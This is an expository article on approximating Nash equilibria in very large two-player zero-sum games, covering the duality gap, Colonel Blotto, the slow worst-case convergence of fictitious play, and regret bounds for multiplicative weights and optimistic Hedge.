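# Approximate Nash equilibria in very large two-player zero-sum games: why general algorithms fail and which structure makes them work

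## What counts as an approximate equilibrium, and when is a game too large to write down?

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Chess and two-player poker are zero-sum games, and so are simple models of elections, advertising battles and patrols against smugglers. Solving such a game means finding, for each player, a strategy that does as well as possible against the strongest opponent. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such strategies exist. Since the late 1940s mathematicians have had a general method for finding them, linear programming, which works when the payoff for every pair of choices can be written down in a table. Many games give each player trillions of choices or more, so no computer can store the table. Computer scientists then settle for nearly optimal strategies, and look for ways to compute them from partial access to the payoffs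 or from some regularity in the rules.

### Payoffs, strategies and the value

The table is the payoff matrix, written A. Each row stands for one action of the first player (the row player), each column for one action of the second (the column player), and the entry where they meet is the amount that the column player pays the row player. He wants it large, she wants it small, and they choose at the same time. Both players have N actions, and the entries lie between 0 and 1. In rock-paper-scissors N is 3, and if a win pays 1, a tie 1/2 and a loss 0, the matrix is this:

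| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Scissors | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

People more often score the game 1, 0 and −1. As von Stengel points out in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (2022), adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change the optimal strategies, and neither does rescaling. Rescaling does change the size of errors, so an advantage of 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1 becomes 0.02 on the scale from −1 to 1.

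A player who always chooses rock loses to paper every time, so players randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and its support is the set of actions with positive probability. A pure action is one the player chooses with certainty. If the row player uses p and the column player uses q, the expected payoff is pᵀAq, the sum of all entries of A, each weighted by its probability. The vector Aq lists the expected payoff of each row against q.

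Suppose the column player plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities q = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Against her, rock earns 1/2, paper earns 1/2 · 1 + 1/4 · 1/2 = 5/8, and scissors earns 3/8. Paper is the best response, the action with the highest expected payoff against the given strategy. No mixture can beat it, because a mixture's payoff is a weighted average of those three numbers. To find a strategy's worst-case payoff, we therefore need to check only the opponent's N pure actions.

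It seems that a player who must reveal a strategy first is at a disadvantage, and with pure actions that is true: in rock-paper-scissors whoever commits first loses. Von Neumann's minimax theorem removes the disadvantage for mixed strategies:

max over p of min over q of pᵀAq = min over q of max over p of pᵀAq.

The common number is the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors it is 1/2, and each player secures it by choosing the three actions with equal probability. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if each strategy secures the value for its player or, equivalently, if neither player can gain by switching.

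### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Step-by-step algorithms seldom land exactly on an equilibrium. The usual measure of how far off they are is the duality gap,

gap(p, q) = maxᵢ (Aq)ᵢ − minⱼ (pᵀA)ⱼ,

that is, the payoff of the row player's best response to q minus the payoff that remains when the column player responds best to p. If one inserts the actual payoff pᵀAq between the two terms, the difference splits into what he would gain by switching and what she would save by switching. Neither part can be negative, so the gap is zero exactly at equilibrium. Some authors call this quantity exploitability, and others keep that word for half of it.

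An ε-equilibrium is a pair of mixed strategies whose duality gap is at most ε. If the row player mixes evenly and the column player leans on rock as above, the gap is 5/8 − 1/2 = 1/8, all of which the row player could gain by switching to his best response. If both lean on rock, the gap is 5/8 − 3/8 = 1/4.

Many authors use a slightly weaker condition, that neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, define an approximate equilibrium this way, as do Daskalakis, Azar and Kim (2010) in their lecture notes, *Topics in Algorithmic Game Theory*. A gap of at most ε implies the per-player condition, and *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) gives a short proof. Conversely, a pair that meets the per-player condition has a gap of at most 2ε, as *A Direct Second-Order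 Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2025) notes. The two rock-leaners reach this bound, since each could gain 1/8 and the gap is 1/4. The choice of definition does not affect growth with N, but it is a common reason why error figures from two papers don't match.

Daskalakis and colleagues also use the gap to bound the game's value. The value is the smallest best-response payoff to which any column strategy can hold the row player, so maxᵢ (Aq)ᵢ is at least the value for every q. Similarly, minⱼ (pᵀA)ⱼ is at most the value for every p. Any pair of strategies therefore places the value in an interval as wide as the pair's gap. For the two rock-leaners, that interval runs from 3/8 to 5/8. A small gap also certifies that a pair is an approximate equilibrium, without any need to trust the algorithm that produced it.

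### Why a written-out matrix is easy

The column player's problem is to choose q, and a number v as small as possible, such that no row earns more than v against q. For rock-paper-scissors, with q = (q₁, q₂, q₃), she must make v small subject to

½q₁ + q₃ ≤ v, q₁ + ½q₂ ≤ v, q₂ + ½q₃ ≤ v,

where the three probabilities are nonnegative and sum to 1. Every expression here is linear in the unknowns, which makes this a linear program. Adding up the three inequalities gives 3/2 ≤ 3v, so v is at least 1/2, and the even mixture attains 1/2.

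Adding the inequalities was an example of linear programming duality. Each inequality belongs to a row, and giving each a weight of 1/3 proved that no column strategy could do better. Those weights are the row player's optimal mixed strategy. In general, the row player's problem of maximizing his guaranteed payoff is the dual of the column player's problem. The strong duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that the two optima are equal, and von Stengel derives the minimax theorem from it. When George Dantzig explained his first ideas on linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann responded with an "eye-popping" lecture on duality, which he conjectured to be equivalent to his own theorem about games. Dantzig's 1951 derivation in the other direction, from games to linear programming, needed an extra assumption. Ilan Adler removed the need for it in 2013 by showing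 how an algorithm for zero-sum games can solve any linear program or certify that it has no optimal solution. Solving games exactly is therefore no easier than linear programming in general.

For a game with N actions a side, the linear program has N + 1 unknowns and N row inequalities. Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method solves it in time polynomial in N and in the number of bits needed to write the entries. On November 24, 2026, the AI company OpenAI released a proof that linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm, one whose number of arithmetic operations does not grow with the length of the numbers. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, and Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, explain the result and its background. The result settles a famous question but does not help with very large games, because the running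 time still depends on N. In general-sum games, where the two payoffs need not add up to a constant, even a written-out table does not help much. Finding an equilibrium with an error of one over a polynomial in N is PPAD-complete, as Golowich (2026) recalls in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*. This makes it as hard as computing fixed points of continuous functions, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

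### Colonel Blotto

Émile Borel introduced the Colonel Blotto game in 1921. Two colonels each split their troops over several battlefields without seeing the other's choice. Whoever sends more troops to a field wins it. In the version used here, the payoff is the share of fields won, with a tie counting as half a field. If one colonel plays (2, 1, 1) and the other (4, 0, 0), the first loses one field, wins two and earns 2/3. Economists and political scientists use the game to model campaigns that spread money over states or markets.

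A player who divides n identical troops among k fields has C(n+k−1, k−1) actions. In *From Duels to Battlefields*, Ahmadinejad, Dehghani and colleagues (2016) give this count as the reason the classical method fails, because its linear program has a variable for each action of one player and a constraint for each action of the other.

| Troops | Fields | Actions per player | Entries in the matrix | Bits to name one action |
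|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 15 | 225 | 4 |
| 100 | 10 | about 4.3 trillion | about 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 42 |
| 200 | 20 | about 10²⁷ | about 10⁵⁴ | 90 |

The value is 1/2 for any number of troops and fields, and finding it requires no computation. Both colonels have the same number of troops and the same options, and their shares always add up to 1. A colonel who copies the other's mixed strategy therefore expects exactly 1/2, so neither can hold the other below that.

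Knowing this doesn't tell a player how to play, even in the smallest version, with 4 troops and 3 fields. A cautious colonel might spread the troops as evenly as possible, with two on a random field and one on each of the others. An opponent who sends two troops to each of two fields then earns 5/9 on average. Choosing among all 15 actions with equal probability, which is optimal in rock-paper-scissors, is not optimal here. The even spread earns 49/90, about 0.544, against it, and if both players choose that way the duality gap is about 0.089. An optimal strategy is to leave one random field empty and put two troops on each of the other two. No action earns more than 1/2 against that. You can check all 15 actions by hand, but with 100 troops and 10 fields a strategy is a probability distribution over 4.3 trillion actions.

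It also matters that the colonels' interests are exactly opposed. In *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*, Pollatos and Kontogiannis (2026) proved that when the players' payoffs on a battlefield need not sum to a constant, finding an approximate equilibrium can be PPAD-hard with only two battlefields.

Action sets become huge when each action consists of many small decisions. A smuggler who drives only north or east through a grid of 20 by 20 blocks has about 138 billion routes between opposite corners. A complete plan for a card game fixes a move for every situation a player might face, so each additional situation multiplies the number of plans. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens.

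### What an algorithm may look at

If the matrix is too large to write down, an algorithm must get information about the payoffs in some other way, and the resources it needs depend heavily on how it does this.

The weakest assumption is that the algorithm can look up single entries. It names a row and a column and receives the payoff, which in Blotto can be computed by comparing two troop allocations field by field. At a billion entries a second, reading one row of the game with 100 troops takes 71 minutes, and reading the whole matrix takes more than 500 million years. In the game with 200 troops, one row takes about 34 billion years.

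In a matrix-vector query, the algorithm submits a mixed strategy and receives the expected payoff of every action of the other player against it. Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford (2026), in *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity*, reach an ε-equilibrium with a number of queries that grows as ε^(−2/3), up to logarithmic factors, which matches known lower bounds. For ε = 0.01, ε^(−2/3) is about 22. The number of queries hardly depends on N, but each answer is a list of N numbers. At eight bytes per number, one answer takes 34 terabytes with 100 troops, which a data centre can manage, but with 200 troops it is too large to store anywhere.

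A best-response oracle is a procedure that takes a mixed strategy and returns only a best response to it. Hazan and Koren let the algorithm pass the strategy as a list of the actions in its support with their probabilities, and count each call as one step. The oracle's input and output can then both be short even when N is astronomical. With such an oracle for each player, an algorithm can check a proposed equilibrium quickly. It calls each oracle once and reads one payoff entry for every action in the two supports, which is enough to compute the duality gap but doesn't show how to find an equilibrium.

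In a succinct game, the algorithm is given the payoff matrix as a short program or circuit that outputs any entry on request. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) uses the standard formal version, the circuit game, in which a Boolean circuit takes the players' actions in binary and outputs the payoffs in binary. This access is at least as strong as the first kind, because the algorithm can run the circuit to get single entries and may also analyse how it works. Speed is now measured against the length of the circuit and of an action's name (90 bits for the largest game in the table), and an algorithm that takes N steps is exponentially slow by that measure.

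Whether a game is "too large" therefore depends on both the game and how an algorithm accesses it. Colonel Blotto with 100 troops and 10 fields is infeasible for a method that reads the whole matrix, but a data centre could run one that needs only vectors of length N. A method that handles allocations as lists of ten numbers needs modest resources, provided that it has a way to obtain best responses. The structure of the payoffs can matter as much as their number. Ahmadinejad and colleagues compute exact equilibria of Blotto in time polynomial in the numbers of troops and fields, because the payoff is a sum over battlefields. *Optimal Strategies of Blotto Games* (2019) keeps the same troop allocations as actions but lets an arbitrary Boolean circuit set the payoffs. Exact solution is then complete for exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every such game exactly in time polynomial in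 the length of its description.

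## How does fictitious play work, and how slowly can it converge?

George Brown proposed fictitious play in a RAND Corporation report in 1949 and published it in 1951. Two players play the game repeatedly. In every round, each player treats the frequencies of the opponent's past actions as a mixed strategy and plays a best response to it. After t rounds, the algorithm returns the two players' frequencies as its approximate equilibrium.

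In the lecture notes by Daskalakis and colleagues, each player only needs to keep one running total per action, which is the payoff that action would have produced over all the rounds so far. When the column player chooses a column, the row player adds its entries to his N totals and plays the row with the largest total. The column player adds the entries of the row he chose to her own totals and plays the column with the smallest total. Fictitious play has no step size to tune.

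### A trace on rock-paper-scissors

A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so every gap is twice as large as on a 0-to-1 scale. Both players start with rock and break ties between equally good actions in the order rock, paper, scissors. Because the game is symmetric, they choose the same action in every round, and one set of totals serves for both.

| Round | Both play | Rock's total | Paper's total | Scissors' total |
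|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | Paper | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Paper | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Paper | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | Scissors | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | Scissors | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 7 | Scissors | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 8 | Scissors | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 9 | Scissors | 2 | −4 | 2 |

The players then choose rock for 7 rounds, paper for 9 and scissors for 11, and each later run is two rounds longer than the one before. While both players choose rock, rock's total doesn't change, because rock ties with rock. Paper's total rises by 1 a round and scissors' falls by 1. The run ends when paper's total passes rock's, and by then scissors' total is so far behind that it takes an even longer run of paper to catch up.

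*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the pattern in closed form. After t = 9k² rounds, each player has chosen rock 3k² − 2k times, paper 3k² times and scissors 3k² + 2k times. Against that history, rock would have earned a total of 2k, paper −4k and scissors 2k. A best response would have earned 2k/(9k²) per round. Both players could gain that much, so the duality gap is 4/(9k), or 4/(3√t). Reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about 18,000 rounds, and reaching 0.001 takes about 1.8 million.

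### Where the slowness comes from

Let D be the gap multiplied by the number of rounds. In the trace, D equals 4k after 9k² rounds. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, prove a short lemma that explains how D behaves. If both players shift a share η of their probability to their current best responses, and these actions are still best responses afterwards, the gap is multiplied by exactly 1 − η. In fictitious play the newest action gets a share of 1/(t+1), so the gap is multiplied by t/(t+1) and D does not change. D never falls, and it can grow only when a best response changes.

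If D never grew, the gap would fall as 1/t. This happens in a continuous-time version of the game, where each player's frequencies move smoothly towards the current best response instead of jumping by a whole round. Christopher Harris proved the 1/t rate for this version in 1998, using a single quantity that decreases along the whole path; *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) outlines his argument. In continuous time, players reach a tie exactly and change direction there. Players who move in whole rounds step past the tie, and the overshoot adds to D at every switch. In rock-paper-scissors, each full cycle adds 4 to D and the nth cycle's length is proportional to n, so D grows like √t and the gap falls like 1/√t. This is slower than the 1/t rate that Harris believed ordinary fictitious play would inherit.

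The worst-case convergence speed of fictitious play therefore depends on how often the best responses can change and how much D grows with each change.

### Robinson's theorem and Karlin's conjecture

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the duality gap of fictitious play goes to zero in every zero-sum game, from any start and however the players break ties. The frequencies approach the set of equilibria but need not converge to one of them. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, gives an example whose payoff matrix has the rows (1, 0, 1/4) and (0, 1, 1/4). The row player secures the value, 1/4, with any mixture that gives each row a probability of at least 1/4. Moon's theorem implies that if the row player starts without prior beliefs, his frequencies never converge under any tie-breaking rule.

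Robinson's proof works by induction, removing one row or column of the matrix at a time. Tracking the constants through the induction shows that the gap on an m-by-n matrix after t rounds is at most of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)). For the smallest Blotto game above, with 15 actions a side, this bound is of order t^(−1/28), so even with a leading constant of 1 it guarantees a gap of 0.01 only after 100²⁸ = 10⁵⁶ rounds.

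In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/2) in all games, and for decades simulations were consistent with this. Regularised versions of fictitious play, which spread their probability over several good actions, are guaranteed to converge at a rate of this order. Their proofs don't carry over, because each player in fictitious play follows the action that has done best so far, and a hostile opponent can exploit that. In an example from the notes by Daskalakis and colleagues, such a player loses about n times as much as the best of its n actions. Any proof of Karlin's rate for fictitious play therefore has to use the fact that the opponent is following the same rule.

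### The first refutation relies on ties

*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) studies the identity-matrix game, in which the row player earns 1 if both players choose the same action and 0 otherwise. In each round, the row player chooses the action the column player has played most often so far, and the column player chooses the action the row player has played least often. Ties are common, and if they are broken in the way that slows convergence most, the gap after t rounds shrinks only as t^(−1/n), where n is the number of actions.

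The construction embeds a slow two-action run in a three-action run. Each cycle starts when the row player has used all three actions equally often and action 3 is the column player's favourite. The column player plays action 3 while the row player plays 1 and 2, until the row player's three counts are equal. Both players then follow the slow two-action run, using only actions 1 and 2, until the column player's counts are equal again. Each cycle takes a number of rounds proportional to D and adds about √D to D. After c cycles, D has grown like c² and the number of rounds t like c³, so the gap falls like 1/c, or t^(−1/3). The same method embeds the three-action run in a four-action run, and so on.

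Every move in this construction is a best response, but no natural player would break ties that way. Daskalakis and Pan therefore separated Karlin's strong conjecture, which allows any tie-breaking, from a weak one, which assumes a fixed or random rule. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) proved the t^(−1/2) rate for every diagonal matrix with positive entries if each player breaks ties by a fixed order of preference. This covers the identity matrix, so the slowness there came entirely from how ties were broken. In the proof, play alternates between two kinds of phase. A pair of consecutive phases adds at most a constant to D and lasts at least D rounds, so D grows at most like the square root of t, as in rock-paper-scissors. The upper bound does not depend on the number of actions.

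The rate also holds for generalised rock-paper-scissors, where n actions form a ring, each action beats one neighbour and loses to the other, and the stakes can differ between pairs. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues proved this in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) for players who start from the same strategy and use any shared tie-breaking rule.

### Wang's game: rock-paper-scissors inside rock-paper-scissors

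Wang disproved the weak conjecture with a 10-by-10 game in which no ties occur after the first round. Nine of the actions form three blocks of three, and each block is a rock-paper-scissors game. The payoffs between blocks are small, from about 0.02 to 0.08, and also form a cycle. Every action in block 2 beats every action in block 1, and likewise block 3 beats block 2 and block 1 beats block 3.

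Suppose play begins in block 1. The players cycle through its three actions as in the trace above, and the block's highest total rises slightly when they switch actions. Each round also adds a little to every total in block 2 and subtracts a little from every total in block 3. The totals in block 2 grow steadily while the rise in block 1 slows, so block 2 eventually catches up. The best response is then in block 2, and both players move there. Now the totals in block 3 rise and those in block 1 fall, until play moves to block 3 and later returns to block 1.

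While the players were in the other two blocks, the totals in block 1 changed by unequal amounts. Wang chose the small payoffs so that these changes undo most of the differences that had built up among the block's three actions. Play in block 1 therefore resumes at a much earlier point on its rock-paper-scissors path, but with all three totals higher. Runs are short early in that path, so the players switch often and never reach the long runs that make ordinary rock-paper-scissors converge at its usual speed.

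The k-th stay in a block lasts about 108k² rounds and raises the highest total by about 4k. After k stays, about 36k³ rounds have passed and the highest total is about 2k². The gap is twice that total divided by the number of rounds t, or about 1/(9k), which is proportional to t^(−1/3). In Wang's simulation, the gap is about 0.36·t^(−1/3). At that rate, reaching a gap of 0.001 takes roughly 50 million rounds, compared with 1.8 million in rock-paper-scissors.

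The figures are less alarming once we adjust for the tenth action's large payoffs. Both players choose this action once, in round 1, to set the starting totals and remove ties. Its payoffs reach about 80, while all the others lie between −1 and 1. If we divide the whole table by 80 to restore the usual scale, the gap after those 50 million rounds is about 0.00001.

### Arbitrarily slow rates

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, apply the idea recursively. For every k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap falls as t^(−1/k), again with a unique best response in every round after the first. They developed the construction in exchanges with ChatGPT and Gemini and checked it in Lean, a proof assistant.

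The recursion starts from a game with rate t^(−1/k), leaves its payoffs unchanged and adds 2k + 3 actions. In the step from rock-paper-scissors to a game with rate t^(−1/3), the players go through rock-paper-scissors cycles q to 2q − 1 in stage q, with cycles numbered from 1. The total of one new action, the endpoint action, stays just below the best total until the last of these cycles is complete. Both players then choose the endpoint action once, which makes the first of six reset actions the best response. The players go through the reset actions in order. Three of them lower the totals of rock, paper and scissors, and the other three raise them again, so that the differences among these totals are the same as at the start of cycle q + 1. Stage q + 1 begins there, at a higher common level.

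The nth cycle has a length proportional to n and raises the highest total by a fixed amount. Stage q therefore takes about q² rounds and adds about q to the highest total. After q stages, the number of rounds t is of order q³ and the highest total is of order q², so the gap is of order 1/q, or t^(−1/3). Applying the recursion to the new game gives t^(−1/4), and so on. Using three copies of the smaller game, as Wang does, would triple the number of actions at every step, whereas with one copy the number grows only as k².

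| k | Actions per player | Rate of the gap | Rounds for a gap of 0.01, if the constant were 1 | Slowest rate that Robinson's proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | t^(−1/2) | 10⁴ | t^(−1/6) |
| 3 | 11 | t^(−1/3) | 10⁶ | t^(−1/20) |
| 4 | 20 | t^(−1/4) | 10⁸ | t^(−1/38) |
| 8 | 76 | t^(−1/8) | 10¹⁶ | t^(−1/150) |

With payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the constant is only about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for the 11-action game and 2 × 10⁻⁵⁶ for the 20-action game. In the 11-action game, almost all of the highest total comes from the first round for a very long time, so the gap at first falls as 2/t. It reaches 0.01 after about 200 rounds, sooner than in rock-paper-scissors, and the t^(−1/3) law takes over only after roughly 10¹⁶ rounds. Abernethy and colleagues chose conservative parameters and don't claim that such extreme payoffs are necessary. Their theorem rules out a guarantee of the form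 C·t^(−γ) with the same γ for all games, even if C may depend on the game. It doesn't give a game in which fictitious play needs an astronomical number of rounds to reach a gap of 0.01.

Much is still unknown about how the convergence rate depends on the number of actions n (last column of the table). The recursion yields an exponent of about 1/√n, while Robinson's proof allows one as small as 1/(2n − 2). With a fixed tie-breaking rule, nobody knows whether an exponent of order 1/n can occur. There is also no general description of the games in which Karlin's rate holds. Whether it holds for random payoffs is open too, although Daskalakis and Pan's simulations were consistent with t^(−1/2).

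### Choosing a better step

Some variants try to recover the 1/t rate of continuous time. Optimistic fictitious play counts the most recent round twice when it computes the best response, as a guess at the next round. *Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proved that D then stays bounded in two-by-two games whose only equilibrium is fully mixed, so the gap falls as 1/t. D also stayed flat over 10,000 rounds in the paper's experiments with 15-action games, but there is no proof for games of that size.

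Markakis and Santorinaios instead change how far the players move. Each round they compute both best responses, then move the players toward them by the share η that makes the new gap as small as possible. This rule can get stuck. In rock-paper-scissors it moves from pure rock to 1/3 rock and 2/3 paper, where paper and scissors are equally good responses. If the tie-breaking rule picks paper again, the best share is zero and the players stop moving. Their "almost greedy" version therefore never lets η fall below a small number δ, so the players keep moving even at such ties.

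Markakis and Santorinaios state a gap of order 1/(κT) after T rounds, where κ depends on the game and measures the best responses' lead over the other actions relative to the size of the gap. This rate holds until the gap reaches about √(δ/κ). With δ = 0.0001 in rock-paper-scissors, the gap levelled off just below 0.01. They could not bound κ. They also define it as the largest such ratio over all pairs of strategies, but their proof needs a lower bound along the path the algorithm takes. The theorem therefore guarantees little for games in which near-ties keep recurring.

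The experiments are more encouraging. A binary search finds η to machine precision in about 50 steps, and on a random 50-by-50 game the method reached a gap of 0.0001 in just over 4 seconds, compared with 195 seconds for ordinary fictitious play. On random games with 50 and 500 actions per player, the gap was roughly N/T. If that pattern continued, the number of rounds needed to reach a given gap would grow in proportion to N, which would be impractical when N is in the trillions.

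### Rounds and the price of a round

The total computation in fictitious play is the number of rounds times the computation per round, and both factors can depend on N. The rates above describe only the number of rounds.

If payoffs are looked up one at a time, each round requires reading about 2N entries, one new column for him and one new row for her. In the Blotto game with 100 troops and 10 fields, a round would take well over two hours at a billion entries a second. If the gap shrank as it does in rock-paper-scissors, reaching a gap of 0.01 would take 18,000 rounds, or nearly five years.

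With a best-response oracle, the work in each round no longer depends on N. After t rounds each player's frequencies involve at most t actions, so the algorithm can store the whole history as two short lists and pass one to the oracle, however many actions the game has. The proven upper bounds still allow the number of rounds to grow exponentially with N, and Hazan and Koren's work on optimization oracles concerns how far any method that relies on best responses can avoid such a dependence.

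## Why do multiplicative weights need few rounds but so much work in each?

Multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, gives some probability to every action and more to those that have done better so far, whereas fictitious play puts all its probability on the action with the best record. The number of rounds Hedge needs grows only with the logarithm of N. The proof uses regret, the difference between what the best single action would have earned and what the player earned.

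### From low regret to equilibrium

Suppose the players play T rounds with mixed strategies p₁, …, p_T and q₁, …, q_T, and let E be the row player's total expected payoff. His regret is the extra amount he would have earned by playing the best single row in every round, and hers is the amount she would have saved with the best single column:

R_row = maxᵢ Σₜ (Aqₜ)ᵢ − E,  R_col = E − minⱼ Σₜ (pₜᵀA)ⱼ.

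Let p̄ and q̄ be the averages of the strategies over the T rounds. Payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities, so a row's total over the T rounds is T times its payoff against q̄, and the same holds for columns against p̄. If we add the two regrets, E cancels:

R_row + R_col = T · gap(p̄, q̄).

The duality gap of the average strategies therefore equals the sum of the two players' average regrets. If each player's average regret is at most ε/2, the average strategies form an ε-equilibrium. The quantity D, used earlier to explain why fictitious play is slow, is the sum of the two players' total regrets. In the rock-paper-scissors trace, both players earn 0 in every round, but each would have earned 2 over the first nine rounds by always playing rock. Each player's total regret is therefore 2, and D is 4.

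In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996), Freund and Schapire used this link to solve games approximately. The journal version is *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999).

Comparison with single actions is enough, even though a player who sticks to one action in rock-paper-scissors does badly. Koehler (2026), in *Playing games with the exponentially weighted forecaster*, explains that the comparison takes the opponent's moves as already fixed, and against fixed moves some single action is always a best response.

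### The Hedge update

Hedge keeps one running total per action, as fictitious play does. The row player chooses row i with probability proportional to e^(ηGᵢ), where Gᵢ is what row i would have earned so far. The column player uses e^(−ηG) because her totals are costs. The learning rate η > 0 sets how strongly the players react to the past.

In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs from 0 to 1, rock earns 1/2, paper 5/8 and scissors 3/8 against the column player's mixture from the first section. After one round against this mixture, fictitious play would choose paper with certainty, while Hedge with η = 1 would choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities of 33%, 38% and 29%. After ten rounds against the same mixture, Hedge's probability of choosing paper rises to 73%.

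To bound the regret, let W be the sum of e^(ηGᵢ) over all N rows. All totals start at 0, so W starts at N. In each round, W is multiplied by the average of e^(ηX), where X is a row's payoff in that round and the average is weighted by the player's current probabilities. Hoeffding's lemma says that for any random X between 0 and 1, the logarithm of this average is at most η times the average of X, plus η²/8. The average of X is the player's expected payoff in that round. After T rounds, therefore,

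ln W ≤ ln N + ηE + η²T/8.

W is also at least as large as any one of its terms, including e^(ηG*), where G* is the total of the best row. Hence ηG* ≤ ln W, and dividing by η gives

R_row = G* − E ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The term (ln N)/η bounds the regret the player builds up while finding the good rows. The best row starts with 1/N of the weight, and to make up a factor of N it must get ahead of the others by (ln N)/η in total payoff. A larger η shortens this search but makes the player overreact to single rounds, which can add as much as ηT/8 to the total regret. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which makes the two terms equal and keeps the average regret to at most √(ln N / (2T)). The same bound holds for the column player.

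The proof assumes nothing about the opponent. It also yields von Neumann's minimax theorem, as Freund and Schapire pointed out, because the two sides of the theorem differ by at most the gap of any pair of strategies, and Hedge finds pairs whose gap is as small as we like.

### The bill for Colonel Blotto

When both players use Hedge, the gap is at most √(2 ln N / T), so 2 ln N / ε² rounds suffice for an ε-equilibrium. In Blotto with 100 troops and 10 fields, N is about 4.3 trillion and ln N is 29.1, so about 23,000 rounds are enough for ε = 0.05 with a learning rate of 0.1.

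| Troops, fields | Actions per player | ln N | Rounds for ε = 0.05 | Weight updates per player | Memory for one list of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3 | 15 | 2.7 | about 2,200 | about 32,000 | 120 bytes |
| 100, 10 | about 4.3 trillion | 29.1 | about 23,000 | about 10¹⁷ | 34 terabytes |
| 200, 20 | about 10²⁷ | 62.2 | about 50,000 | about 5 × 10³¹ | about 9 × 10²⁷ bytes |

From the smallest game to the largest, the number of rounds grows by a factor of 23, while the number of updates per round grows by a factor of about 10²⁶. In the middle game, one player's updates would take about three years at a billion per second, or little more than a day if split across a thousand machines. In the game with 200 troops, the updates would take more than a million years even at a billion billion per second.

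These figures leave out the work of finding the payoffs. Hedge never lowers a probability to zero, so each player faces a mixture of all N opposing actions. A program that looks up single entries has to read the whole matrix to compute the expected payoffs exactly. With 100 troops, reading it would take more than 500 million years in each of the 23,000 rounds. The table's counts apply if a separate procedure answers the matrix-vector queries. They also apply approximately if each player samples one action from the opponent's mixture and reads a single row or column.

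Freund and Schapire also analysed a variant in which only one player uses Hedge and the other plays a best response in every round. The second player's regret can't be positive, so the gap is at most √(ln N / 2T), and about 5,800 rounds are enough in the middle game. Her average strategy uses at most 5,800 of the 4.3 trillion actions. But her opponent still mixes over all his actions, so finding her best response by lookup again means reading the whole matrix.

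### Using the last round as a forecast

No algorithm can guarantee an average regret that shrinks faster than √(ln N / T), up to a constant, against an arbitrary opponent. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim point out in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Algorithms for Zero-Sum Games* that this limit need not apply when two cooperating algorithms solve a game, because neither faces a worst-case opponent. They designed the first no-regret method whose gap falls almost as fast as 1/T when both players use it, but it needs careful coordination between the players, and they asked whether a simple variant of multiplicative weights could do as well.

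Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013), in *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences*, found one, now called optimistic Hedge. Each player counts the latest round's payoffs twice, as optimistic fictitious play does, and otherwise follows Hedge:

pₜ(i) is proportional to exp(η(Gᵢ + gᵢ)),

where Gᵢ is row i's total over all earlier rounds and gᵢ is its payoff in the last one. The extra gᵢ is a forecast that the coming round will resemble the last. If both players change their strategies slowly, it is a good forecast.

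In Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, the proof rests on a regret bound that depends on how much the payoffs change. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and η = 1/2, Tsuchiya (2025), in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge*, gives constants for which the row player's bound becomes

R_row ≤ 2 ln N + ½ Σₜ (change in his payoffs)² − ½ Σₜ (change in his strategy)².

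The change in the row player's payoffs is the largest change in any row's payoff since the previous round, and the change in his strategy is the sum of the absolute changes in his probabilities. The same bound holds for the column player, with her payoffs and strategy.

His payoffs change only when she changes her strategy, and by no more than her strategy changes. So when we add the two bounds, the negative term in hers cancels the positive term in his, and vice versa. The summed regret therefore never exceeds 4 ln N + 1, however many rounds they play. The 1 covers the first round, which has no earlier round to use as a forecast. In the corresponding bound for ordinary Hedge, the positive term contains the size of the payoffs instead of their change, and it grows with every round.

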